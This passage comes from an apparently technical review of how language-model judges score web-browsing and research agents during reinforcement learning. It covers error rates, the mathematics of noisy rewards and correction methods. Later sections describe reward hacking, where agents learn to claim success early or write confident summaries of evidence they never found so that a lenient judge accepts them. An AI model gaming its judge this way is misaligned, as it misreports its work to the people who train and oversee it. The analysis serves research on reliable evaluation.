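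To score process fairly, the judge has to penalize only the failures the agent could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing a fact or giving up after one try. It shouldn't lower the score because a product is sold out, a business has closed or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated visitors) stops the agent.

The fourth principle concerns screenshots. A judge can miss important evidence if it reads only the last few or reads them all at once. The Universal Verifier rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for that criterion. It also scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and then with the screenshots, and looks for differences. In one attempt, it found that the agent had reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper, although a screenshot of the abstract showed 2.8%.

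The headline result is a false-positive rate of 1%, against 45% for the WebVoyager judge and 22% for WebJudge. These figures come from 140 attempts by Fara-7B, a small browsing agent from Microsoft, which the company's own experts labelled. The three judges used different language models, however. Rosset and colleagues also ran the older judges with GPT-5.2 and the Universal Verifier with older models, so the effects of design and model can be separated:

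| Judge design | Language model | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 0.52 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier | o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 0.60 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.36 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 |

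The Universal Verifier's design raises J by between 0.15 and 0.31 with every model. But its near-zero false-positive rate also depends on using GPT-5.2, which is a strict judge in all three designs. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier still accepts more than a third of failed attempts. The drawback of GPT-5.2's strictness is that the verifier also rejects about a third of successful attempts.

The researchers developed the Universal Verifier on these same 140 attempts, over 32 experiments, so it may do less well on new ones. A second test used 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, with labels from outside annotators. The Universal Verifier's false-positive rate was 8%, compared with 60% for the WebVoyager judge and 40% for WebJudge, but the annotators settled these labels after reading its verdict and reasons. Measured against the labels they gave before seeing its output, it rejected 62%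 of successes and accepted 5% of failures, for a J of only 0.33.

Of the 34 outcome labels that changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some of the changes were clearly improvements. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set the right filters, then learned from the judge's output that a cheaper car was visible in the results. Other labels may have changed because a detailed explanation is persuasive, so the true error rates on this set probably lie between those calculated from the original labels and those calculated from the revised ones.

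The method also takes many language model calls, with 65 for a typical attempt that has 47 screenshots and three criteria. At that rate, the 43,200 verdicts needed for an OpenWebRL training run would take 2.8 million calls, though OpenWebRL's attempts are shorter. Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier only for agreement with people, so its effect as a training reward is unknown.

### Most judges are too lenient

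*OSReward* has the widest comparison of judges. Sun and colleagues had agents from four model families attempt tasks on websites, phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The dataset has 1,019 labelled attempts, 43% of them successful. It includes a subset of 284 hard attempts, mostly ones the three labellers had disagreed on. The researchers tested 27 general-purpose models as judges, and two they had trained for the job. The table gives some of their results as error rates.

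| Judge | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | False-positive rate, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 0.80 | 30% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B (trained as a judge) | 14% | 13% | 0.73 | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 19% | 0.68 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 3% | 0.66 | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (OS-Shepherd-9B before training) | 40% | 1% | 0.59 | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | 0.2% | 0.46 | 99% |

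Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 89.7%. On the hard subset, its accuracy fell to 69.7%. A judge that rejected every attempt would do about as well, since 70% of the attempts in that subset are failures.

Overall, the judges accepted three failures for every success they rejected. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task. This fits with the importance of text in their verdicts, because a failed attempt often ends with the agent confidently claiming to have finished, and a judge that relies on the agent's account will tend to accept that claim.

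Simple ways of improving a judge did little. Asking for more reasoning helped weak judges by a few points and the best ones hardly at all. A majority vote among the top three judges was only about a point more accurate than the best one alone, because they tend to misjudge the same attempts. Running the same judge twice on the same attempt, with some randomness in its output, also changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. Average accuracy stays the same, but in training each verdict is the reward for a particular attempt, so a changed verdict changes that attempt's reward.

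Training a small judge worked better. Sun and colleagues collected nearly 100,000 examples on which several strong judges agreed and trained two Qwen3.5 models on them. They then trained both models further on failures that look like successes. The smaller model, OS-Shepherd-9B, went from accepting 40% of failures to 14%, though it also rejected more successes. Sun and colleagues estimate that 51,200 verdicts, enough for a modest training run, would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

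### Training on a judge's verdict

*WebRL* (2024), one of the earlier systems to use a judge's verdicts as rewards, trained its own judge for an agent that read web pages as text on self-hosted sites. More recent systems work from screenshots and often use a general-purpose model as the judge. In *WEBLICA*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) train an agent on copies of real websites and on thousands of invented ones. They could in principle write a check for each task on sites they control, but the invented sites alone have more than 44,000 training tasks, so they use GPT-4o as the judge instead. Its verdicts agreed with people's 88% of the time. Training raised their 8-billion-parameter agent's score on Online-Mind2Web from 28.6% to 39.2%.

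OpenWebRL is a more direct test, because Yang and colleagues trained the same agent with different judges. They started with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small model that reads text and images. They first trained it to imitate 412 successful attempts that GPT-4.1 had picked out from a much larger model's output. They then used reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks on live websites. The model attempted each task in groups of five, and the researchers discarded groups in which every attempt got the same reward.

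The judge scores only some attempts. An attempt that runs out of steps or never gives a final answer gets 0 without a call to the judge, and one that ends with repeated format errors gets −1. When the judge times out or the browser system fails, the researchers can leave the attempt out of the training update.

GPT-4.1, the standard judge, cost about 1.3 cents per verdict. To avoid this cost, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce its explanations and verdicts on 12,500 attempts. At that price, labelling those attempts would cost about $160, less than a third of the $545 for a full training run. The table gives the success rates of the resulting agents.

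| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After training with GPT-4.1 as judge | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| After training with the small judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

The agents' averages are almost identical, but their scores differ by about five points on two of the benchmarks, in opposite directions. The gap is seven of 150 tasks on DeepShop and about 31 of 595 on WebVoyager, and the WebVoyager gap is harder to attribute to chance. Despite these differences, the small judge is a usable replacement.

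Yang and colleagues also tried Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without special training. The agent's reward during training rose higher than with the other judges, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web ended up much lower. They call this reward hacking and show it only as curves. The failed judge had about as many parameters as the successful one, so size alone can't explain the difference. Leniency is a likely cause, since the Qwen3-VL models that *OSReward* tested without special training were among the most lenient judges. If a judge accepts unfinished tasks, an agent can raise its reward by claiming success earlier.

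The small judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 attempts it had not seen before. This figure measures how well it copies GPT-4.1, including any mistakes GPT-4.1 makes. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* is a better check because people supplied its labels. On that benchmark, the small judge had 72.8% precision and 72.5% recall, while GPT-4o had 68.1% precision and 80.3% recall. The benchmark's attempts came from agents with different actions and lacked the browser messages the small judge usually receives, so it may do better on OpenWebRL's own attempts.

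### When judges also grade the tests

The success rates in the last table also come from judges. WebVoyager and DeepShop use GPT-4o, and Online-Mind2Web uses o4-mini. Rosset and colleagues scored attempts by two agents with both the Universal Verifier and each benchmark's own judge, and their results show how much the choice of judge can matter.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate, benchmark's judge | Success rate, Universal Verifier |
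|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |

The Universal Verifier rejects many successes, so the true rates are probably in between. Even so, a reported success rate of 74% on WebVoyager could be well above the rate human graders would find.

Comparisons between agents are safer if the benchmark's judge is equally lenient with all of them. Training could make the judge more lenient with some agents than others, as it could with Wan and colleagues' two Gemini judges. OpenWebRL's agents learned from GPT-4.1's verdicts, directly or through the small judge, and all the test judges are also OpenAI models. Weaknesses shared by the training and test judges could explain some of the improvement from 52.0% to 68.4%, but probably not all of it. The agent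 trained with Qwen3-VL-8B as its judge learned to satisfy that judge but did badly on the tests, so the test judge was not easy to fool in the same way.

Yang and colleagues reviewed 100 failed attempts by hand and attributed 51% to blocked pages and other access problems, and 9% to unclear tasks or judge errors. The 9% figure suggests that the judge rejects few successful attempts. A similar review of accepted attempts would be more useful, because lenient judges err by accepting failures.

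The access problems also show why the choice between process and outcome matters in training. An outcome reward gives 0 to an agent that did everything right until a page blocked it, while a process score would give it credit. But a process score would also reward well-executed attempts that leave the user with nothing, and agents would have more parts of the score to exploit.

### Rubrics and rankings for research reports

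Developers usually score long research reports with a rubric, because a report can be better or worse in many ways, whereas a shopping task either succeeds or fails. Some developers also use the rubric to check whether the cited pages support the report's claims, which a later section covers.

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the agent improves. Suppose a rubric for a report on heat pumps has five criteria, and all eight attempts meet every one. They all get the same score, so the agent learns nothing from them, even if some of the reports are much better than others. The agent may also have learned a bad habit that the rubric doesn't penalize.

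*DR Tulu* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, scores reports with a rubric that changes during training. A language model first searches the web and writes criteria based on what it finds, so the criteria don't depend only on its memory. As training continues, it compares the agent's latest attempts and writes new criteria for the differences between them. Some reward a strength that only a few reports have, and others penalize a weakness. The system keeps the criteria whose scores vary most between attempts and drops those that now give every attempt the same score.

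In the heat-pump example, a new criterion might be whether the report separates installation costs from running costs. If three of the eight reports do this, they now score 6/6 and the others 5/6. The mean is 0.896, so the three have an advantage of +0.104 and the other five −0.063, and the agent can again learn from the differences between reports.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter agent did substantially better than earlier open research agents on four benchmarks that require long answers, and about as well as some commercial agents. Language models also grade these benchmarks using rubrics, so the benchmarks share some of the reward's weaknesses.

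Judges who score reports one at a time also tend to give them all similar scores, which is the problem *ArenaRL* (2026) starts from. If eight travel plans score between 0.78 and 0.82, and the same plan's score can vary by 0.03 between readings, much of the difference between their scores is noise. Dividing by the standard deviation would magnify that noise.

ArenaRL has the judge compare two attempts at a time and turns the results into a ranking, which determines each attempt's advantage. Comparing every pair among eight attempts takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 comparisons, and among sixteen it takes 120. A knockout tournament needs only 7 or 15, but if two of the best attempts meet in the first round, one of them finishes too low. ArenaRL therefore ranks the attempts roughly beforehand and keeps the strongest apart in the early rounds. The number of comparisons still grows in proportion to the number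 of attempts, and the resulting advantages were almost as accurate as those from comparing every pair. Agents trained this way did better on open-ended travel planning and research tasks than agents trained with standard methods that score each attempt separately.

A ranking doesn't show how good the attempts are overall. The best of eight poor reports still gets a positive advantage, and an excellent report can still come last. Small differences also count as much as large ones, so a judge that slightly prefers longer reports could train the agent to write longer reports in every group where the reports are otherwise equal.

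## Working out what scoring errors do to training

The effect of a judge's errors on training depends on how often the agent succeeds and on whether the errors follow a pattern that the agent can learn. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong results and rejects 10% of correct ones, about 95% of its rewards go to correct results when the agent succeeds half the time. When the agent succeeds one time in twenty, which is common on hard browsing questions, more than half of the rewards go to wrong results.

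### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose the scorer's errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the result is correct. Call the false-positive rate a and the false-negative rate b. A correct result then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. The difference is J:

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b = J

If a share s of the attempts in a group are correct, the group's average reward is s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a, which simplifies to a + Js. Subtracting this gives the average advantages:

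- **Correct attempts:** (1 − b) − (a + Js) = J(1 − s)
- **Wrong attempts:** a − (a + Js) = −Js

A perfect scorer gives correct attempts an advantage of 1 − s and wrong ones −s, and random errors multiply both by J on average. In the regiment example, where two of eight attempts were correct, the advantages were +0.75 and −0.25. The judge above has a J of 0.85, so they shrink to +0.64 and −0.21 on average. If J is 0, correct and wrong attempts have the same average advantage and the agent learns nothing useful. If J is negative, the signs reverse and training favours wrong answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average training update shrinks by the same factor, J.

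The derivation assumes that the scorer treats all correct results alike and all wrong results alike. Errors on different attempts can be related, because the averages are the same even if the scorer tends to fail on several attempts at once. Error rates can also differ between questions, in which case each question has its own J. A scorer with a good J overall can still train the agent toward wrong answers on some questions, such as those with an outdated reference answer.

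Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the factor. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the share of the signal that remains is:

J × √(s(1 − s)) / √(q(1 − q)), where q = a + Js

Here q is the share of attempts that the scorer rewards. The first square root is the standard deviation that perfect rewards would have, and the second is the standard deviation of the actual rewards. The result is also the correlation between reward and correctness. On hard questions, false positives make the rewards vary more than perfect rewards would, so dividing by their standard deviation shrinks the useful part of the signal further.

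### A judge and a rule on hard questions

If 50 of 1,000 attempts (5%) are correct, the judge rewards 45 of them. It also rewards 5% of the 950 wrong attempts, or 47.5 on average. Only 45 of its 92.5 rewards, or 48.6%, go to correct attempts. The table compares this judge with a string rule that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 30% of correct ones.

| | Judge | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate / false-negative rate | 5% / 10% | 0% / 30% |
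| J | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Share of rewards that go to correct attempts, at 50% success | 94.7% | 100% |
| Share of rewards that go to correct attempts, at 5% success | 48.6% | 100% |
| Signal left after dividing by the standard deviation, at 50% success | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Signal left after dividing by the standard deviation, at 5% success | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Groups of eight with unequal rewards, at 5% success | 54% | 25% |

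The judge has the higher J, but the rule's rewards are a better guide to correctness when the agent's success rate is below about 18%. On the harder questions that Wan and colleagues kept, with success rates of 2.5% to 10%, between 32% and 67% of the judge's rewards would go to correct attempts.

The last row shows that more groups contribute to training with the judge, but some of these groups contain only wrong answers. A perfect scorer would give unequal rewards in only 34% of groups. In the other 66%, all eight attempts are wrong, and the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. So in 22% of all groups, the agent trains on differences between wrong answers. The rule rejects some of the few correct attempts, and the agent learns nothing from groups where the rule rejects every correct attempt.

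### Errors that average out and errors that don't

In a group of eight wrong attempts with one false positive, the false positive has an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven attempts have −0.125. If the error is random, each attempt is equally likely to be the false positive, so its average advantage is (0.875 − 7 × 0.125)/8 = 0. The actual update still pushes the agent towards one of the wrong answers, but over many groups these pushes tend to cancel out, while the smaller push towards correct answers accumulates.

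Cancelling out scoring errors takes more attempts. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/s², where s is the signal left after dividing by the standard deviation. At a success rate of 5%, training needs about 2.4 times as many attempts with the judge as with a perfect scorer, and 1.5 times as many with the rule. A run of 12,800 attempts, like the one Tai and colleagues report, would need about 31,000 with the judge's errors.

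Systematic errors depend on something about the question or the attempt, so they don't cancel. Suppose the judge accepts every wrong attempt whose answer claims to have double-checked each clue, and 5% of wrong attempts make this claim. The false-positive rate is still 5% and J is still 0.85. But if 5% of attempts are correct, wrong attempts that make the claim have an average advantage of +0.91, compared with +0.81 for correct attempts, which the judge sometimes rejects. Training would make the claim more common, which would raise the false-positive rate. The next section covers errors that the agent can trigger.

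Other systematic errors depend on the question, such as those caused by a wrong reference answer.

### Whether errors slow learning or limit it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model what happens over a whole training run. They treat the possible ways of answering a question as competing options, each with some probability, and work out how GRPO moves probability between them. In their simplest version, with p as the probability of a wrong answer and η as the learning rate, p changes at the rate:

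−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the actual rewards. Whenever J is positive, p keeps falling towards 0, and scoring errors only change how fast. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a scorer whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

This result assumes unlimited training without a KL penalty, which many developers add to keep the agent close to the model it started from. Random errors shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers but leave the penalty unchanged, so training levels off at a lower success rate. Without division by the standard deviation, the final odds of success are the starting odds multiplied by e^(J/β), where β is the penalty's strength. If the agent starts at 5% and β is 0.25, training raises this to 74% with a perfect scorer and 61% with the judge that has a J of 0.85.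 More training would not close that gap. When the penalty is weak, with a β of 0.01, both end at almost 100%.

### Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards

Researchers have measured these effects almost entirely on mathematics, code and rubric-scored questions. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of scorer errors for agents. Wan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each compared browsing agents trained with different scorers, but neither group deliberately set the error rates. The experiments below are therefore better evidence of how errors affect training than of how many errors a browsing agent can tolerate.

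Researchers usually start with a nearly perfect scorer, such as a set of program tests, and flip some of its verdicts during training. They then test the trained model with the original scorer.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs on 10,239 problems, with groups of eight attempts and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times and tested the models on 594 other problems. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these on the first attempt.

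| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect. Training with a J of 0 barely changed the model, and a J of only −0.1 destroyed its ability to solve the problems. With a J of 0.7, the model improved 73% as much as it did with perfect scoring. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the models trained with scoring errors would have caught up.

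Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used Python problems, with 374 for training and 90 for testing. Each problem has three tests, and the reward is the share the program passes. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for whole groups of attempts. With Qwen3 8B, the average score late in training was 0.890 without errors. It stayed within 1 point of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups, was 2 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be more than 1 point.

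Reversing whole groups is a mild kind of error. If the scorer reverses a group with probability p, the advantages change sign with probability p, so on average they are (1 − 2p) times the correct advantages, which is the factor expected from J. But if all eight attempts fail, reversing the group marks all eight as successes. Their rewards are still equal, so the agent learns nothing from the error. On hard browsing questions, much of the harm comes from single false positives in groups where every attempt failed, and reversing whole groups can't reproduce that harm.

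Plesner and colleagues found larger losses when they introduced scoring errors into single attempts rather than whole groups of attempts. With a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B's best score fell from 0.900 without errors to 0.891 when they reversed whole groups and 0.864 when they reversed single attempts, though they ran the single-attempt version only twice. Real errors probably fall between the two kinds. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule's failures on eight attempts at the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although part of this may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

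Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of math questions, which left J at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.85% after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was higher, at 0.4.

El Mansouri and colleagues report much larger losses in some of their tests. They flipped individual rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the harder MATH dataset, and did not divide by the standard deviation.

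| Model and dataset | False-positive / false-negative rate | J | Accuracy, perfect scoring | Accuracy, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |

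The last two models had the same error rates and almost the same accuracy with perfect scoring, but one lost 0.2 points and the other 27.4. J alone therefore can't predict how many points a particular model will lose.

### Which kind of error costs more

At a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model did better with false negatives than with false positives. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, varying each error rate from 0% to 50% and using 8, 16 or 32 attempts per question.

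Dividing by the standard deviation may explain the difference. Suppose two scorers have the same J, but one makes only false positives and the other only false negatives. By the formula above, false positives weaken the signal more if the agent succeeds less than half the time, and the reverse is true if it succeeds more than half the time. Rad and colleagues' model started with a success rate of about 13%, where the remaining signal would be 0.23 with their false positives and 0.52 with their false negatives.

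The equations that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to their results show the same pattern. For the larger model, which reached about 61% accuracy with perfect scoring and eight attempts per question, final accuracy was 2.3 points lower with a 50% false-negative rate than with a 50% false-positive rate. For the smaller model, which reached about 40%, it was 4.4 points lower with the false positives. This evidence is weak because they ran each setting only once and the equations fit only roughly. The equation for the larger model also predicts that moderate errors of either kind would be better than perfect scoring. For browsing agents, though, the theory and Rad and colleagues' experiment both suggest that false positives are the bigger problem on hard questions.

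Mitsuhashi and colleagues also tested whether more attempts per question can make up for scoring errors. More attempts helped at every error rate, but good scorers still led to better results than bad ones when the number of attempts was the same. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 30%, the larger model with 64 attempts per question beat the same model with perfect scoring and only four. Extra attempts can therefore compensate for errors, but making 16 times as many would take a lot of compute for an agent that spends dozens of steps on each attempt.

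### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some of these studies conclude that an imperfect scorer is good enough, while others conclude that scoring errors seriously damage training. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of this conflict disappears once you separate the experiments by type of error and training setup.

The clearest case is an experiment by Zhu and Kang, described in the survey, that used the model's own wrong answers as references, so the scorer rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, so the scoring errors didn't consistently favour a particular wrong answer. A browsing question with a wrong reference is closer to Zhu and Kang's experiment if the agent tends to find the same mistaken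 page as the pipeline that wrote the question.

Training setups differ too. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed amount, with a KL penalty but without clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of what the model wrote. In a short test that restored clipping, the accuracy of the model trained with scoring errors rose by about 6 points, so some of their large accuracy losses may come from the setup.

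The effect of scoring errors also depends on the model. In one experiment in the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though random rewards have a J of 0 and should teach the model nothing. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a Qwen model's improvement on an old mathematics benchmark is poor evidence that the model can tolerate scoring errors. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

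### Cheap judges as scorers

Random flips don't reproduce the patterns in a real judge's mistakes, so Plesner and colleagues also replaced their program tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871 when trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 when they ran the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its best score was 0.704, and it later fell to 0.652 even as the judge's rewards rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's rewards went to wrong results.

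A larger study, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026), compared judges on rubric-scored questions. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical questions, and also trained the largest on legal and financial questions. They tested 52 models as judges and selected 12 to score answers during training. They used three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, to grade the trained models and to measure each training judge's F1, which here combines its precision and recall on individual rubric criteria.

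Training with a higher-F1 judge did not always produce a better model. GPT oss 20B's grades agreed with the expensive judges' grades more than Grok 4.20's did, but the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 on the medical questions after training with GPT oss 20B as the judge and 0.46 after training with Grok. It scored 0.45 after training with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model. Grading 1,000 medical questions cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6.

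| Choice of judge | Average gap from the best judge tested | Share of the possible improvement | Saving on grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.0 point | 95% | 98.8% |
| Cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy, or the cheapest available if none qualified | 2.7 points | 82% | 99.7% |

Some losses were larger than the averages suggest. On the full set of medical questions, the second choice was 6.2 points behind the best judge and achieved only 46% of the possible improvement. The researchers also chose Gemma after seeing the training results, so a developer starting a new project couldn't be sure of choosing as good a judge. They didn't train a model with any of the three expensive judges, so they couldn't tell whether the savings led to a worse model.

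Training with a cheap judge can also lower a model's score. The 1.7-billion-parameter model ended well below its starting score after training with LFM2 24B, a judge with an F1 of only 0.54 on the hard medical questions. Qwen3 8B also ended below its starting score when it acted as its own judge, although its F1 on those questions was about 0.76. Gemma 4 26B had the same F1 as Qwen3 8B but was one of the best judges for training.

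Part of the reason could be that agreement counts every wrong verdict, while training depends only on score differences within a group. If a judge wrongly passes the same criterion in all eight attempts, every score rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change. A judge that wrongly passes that criterion only in longer answers could make fewer mistakes and still do more harm, because the agent learns to write longer answers.

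### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a scorer's two error rates, a simple formula can remove the effect of random errors on the average reward. A later section covers how to estimate the rates. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r with:

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the judge with 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, a reward of 1 becomes 1.118 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.059. A correct attempt then gets an average reward of 0.9 × 1.118 − 0.1 × 0.059 = 1, and a wrong one gets 0.05 × 1.118 − 0.95 × 0.059 = 0, the same averages a perfect scorer would give.

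Once the group's mean is subtracted, the correction only divides every advantage by J. When J is 0.1, every advantage becomes ten times as large. This amplifies the useful signal and the noise equally, and it doesn't identify any false positives. If the two error rates are the same for every question, the effect is like raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the correction completely, so El Mansouri and colleagues also replace that standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under perfect scoring.

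When scores were flipped at random, the correction usually helped. With a 10% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate, it raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 59.8% to 71.0%. The model reached only 65.7% with perfect scoring, so removing the effect of errors can't fully explain the gain. The larger updates may have helped for other reasons. With real reward models, whose errors are less random, the gains ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K without division by the standard deviation, and from 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming problems.

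*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of formula a backward correction. It also proposes a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate, b. The forward correction changes how much each attempt counts in the update, so that the average update points in the right direction even if its size is wrong. For example, rewarded attempts can have a weight of b and rejected attempts a weight of b − 1. If b is 0.1, correct attempts then have an average weight of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Wrong attempts have an average weight of −J, so training makes them less likely and correct attempts more likely. The false-positive rate affects only the size of the average update.

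To estimate b during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers a rule rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough. When a rule rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real scorers, the two corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule alone.

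Both corrections assume that error rates depend only on whether a result is correct. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, where the wrong references came from the model's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. It could reduce the weight of rewarded attempts in general, but it could not identify those rewarded for repeating a mistake. The only remedy that worked was rechecking the reference answers.

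## How agents learn to exploit a judge

A judge can make more mistakes as training goes on, even if the judge stays the same, because the agent's answers change. If the judge tends to accept wrong answers with a certain feature, such as a confident summary of the evidence, training can make that feature more common. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the agent's reward rises without the agent getting better at the task.

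Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions without browsing. The clearest browsing example is OpenWebRL's agent, which learned to satisfy its untrained Qwen3-VL-8B judge but did badly on tests.

### How one false positive becomes a habit

Suppose that in 1% of attempts at a hard question, an agent stops searching early and writes a confident summary of evidence it never found. These attempts are always wrong, but the judge accepts 60% of them. The other 99% of attempts are honest, 5% of them are right, and the judge scores them all correctly. The summary can then spread in three steps:

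1. By chance, one attempt in a group of eight contains the summary and the judge accepts it, while the other seven attempts fail. The accepted attempt has an advantage of +0.875.
2. The update makes everything the model wrote in the accepted attempt more likely, including the summary.
3. Later groups contain more summaries, and the judge accepts most of those too.

| Attempts with the summary | Average reward | Share of rewards that go to summaries | Judge's false-positive rate | Correct attempts |
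|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 | 11% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 0.160 | 75% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 0.545 | 99% | 54% | 0.5% |

The judge accepts 60% of summaries throughout, but its false-positive rate rises from 0.6% to 54%. J falls from 0.99 to 0.46 but stays positive. Even so, writing a summary is much easier for the agent to learn than answering correctly, and a summary gets an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.05 for an honest attempt.

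This happens only if the agent already produces the feature often enough for the judge to reward it, and the feature earns more reward than an honest attempt. If honest attempts succeeded 70% of the time, the summary would have an average advantage of about −0.10, and training would make it rarer.

### Testing the two conditions

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested these conditions on mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven judges that see the reference answer. They listed 14 kinds of answer with no real content. Before each training run, they measured how often the model produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it.

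The original model almost never wrote such answers (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers added them to the examples it imitated before reinforcement learning. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model then learned to exploit the judge. In all 12, the first kind of answer it exploited was the one with the highest product of the judge's acceptance rate and the model's own frequency of writing it. The kind with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six of these runs, and the kind the model wrote most often came first in only two.

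A second score that Lyu and colleagues tested also takes the reward for other attempts into account:

p × (c − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here p is the share of attempts with the feature, c is the chance that the judge accepts an attempt with the feature, and q is the share of all attempts that it accepts. If c is below q, the score is negative and training should discourage the feature. In one run, the judge accepted one kind of answer 30% of the time, but that kind never spread because the judge was already accepting all attempts at nearly the same rate, 26%.

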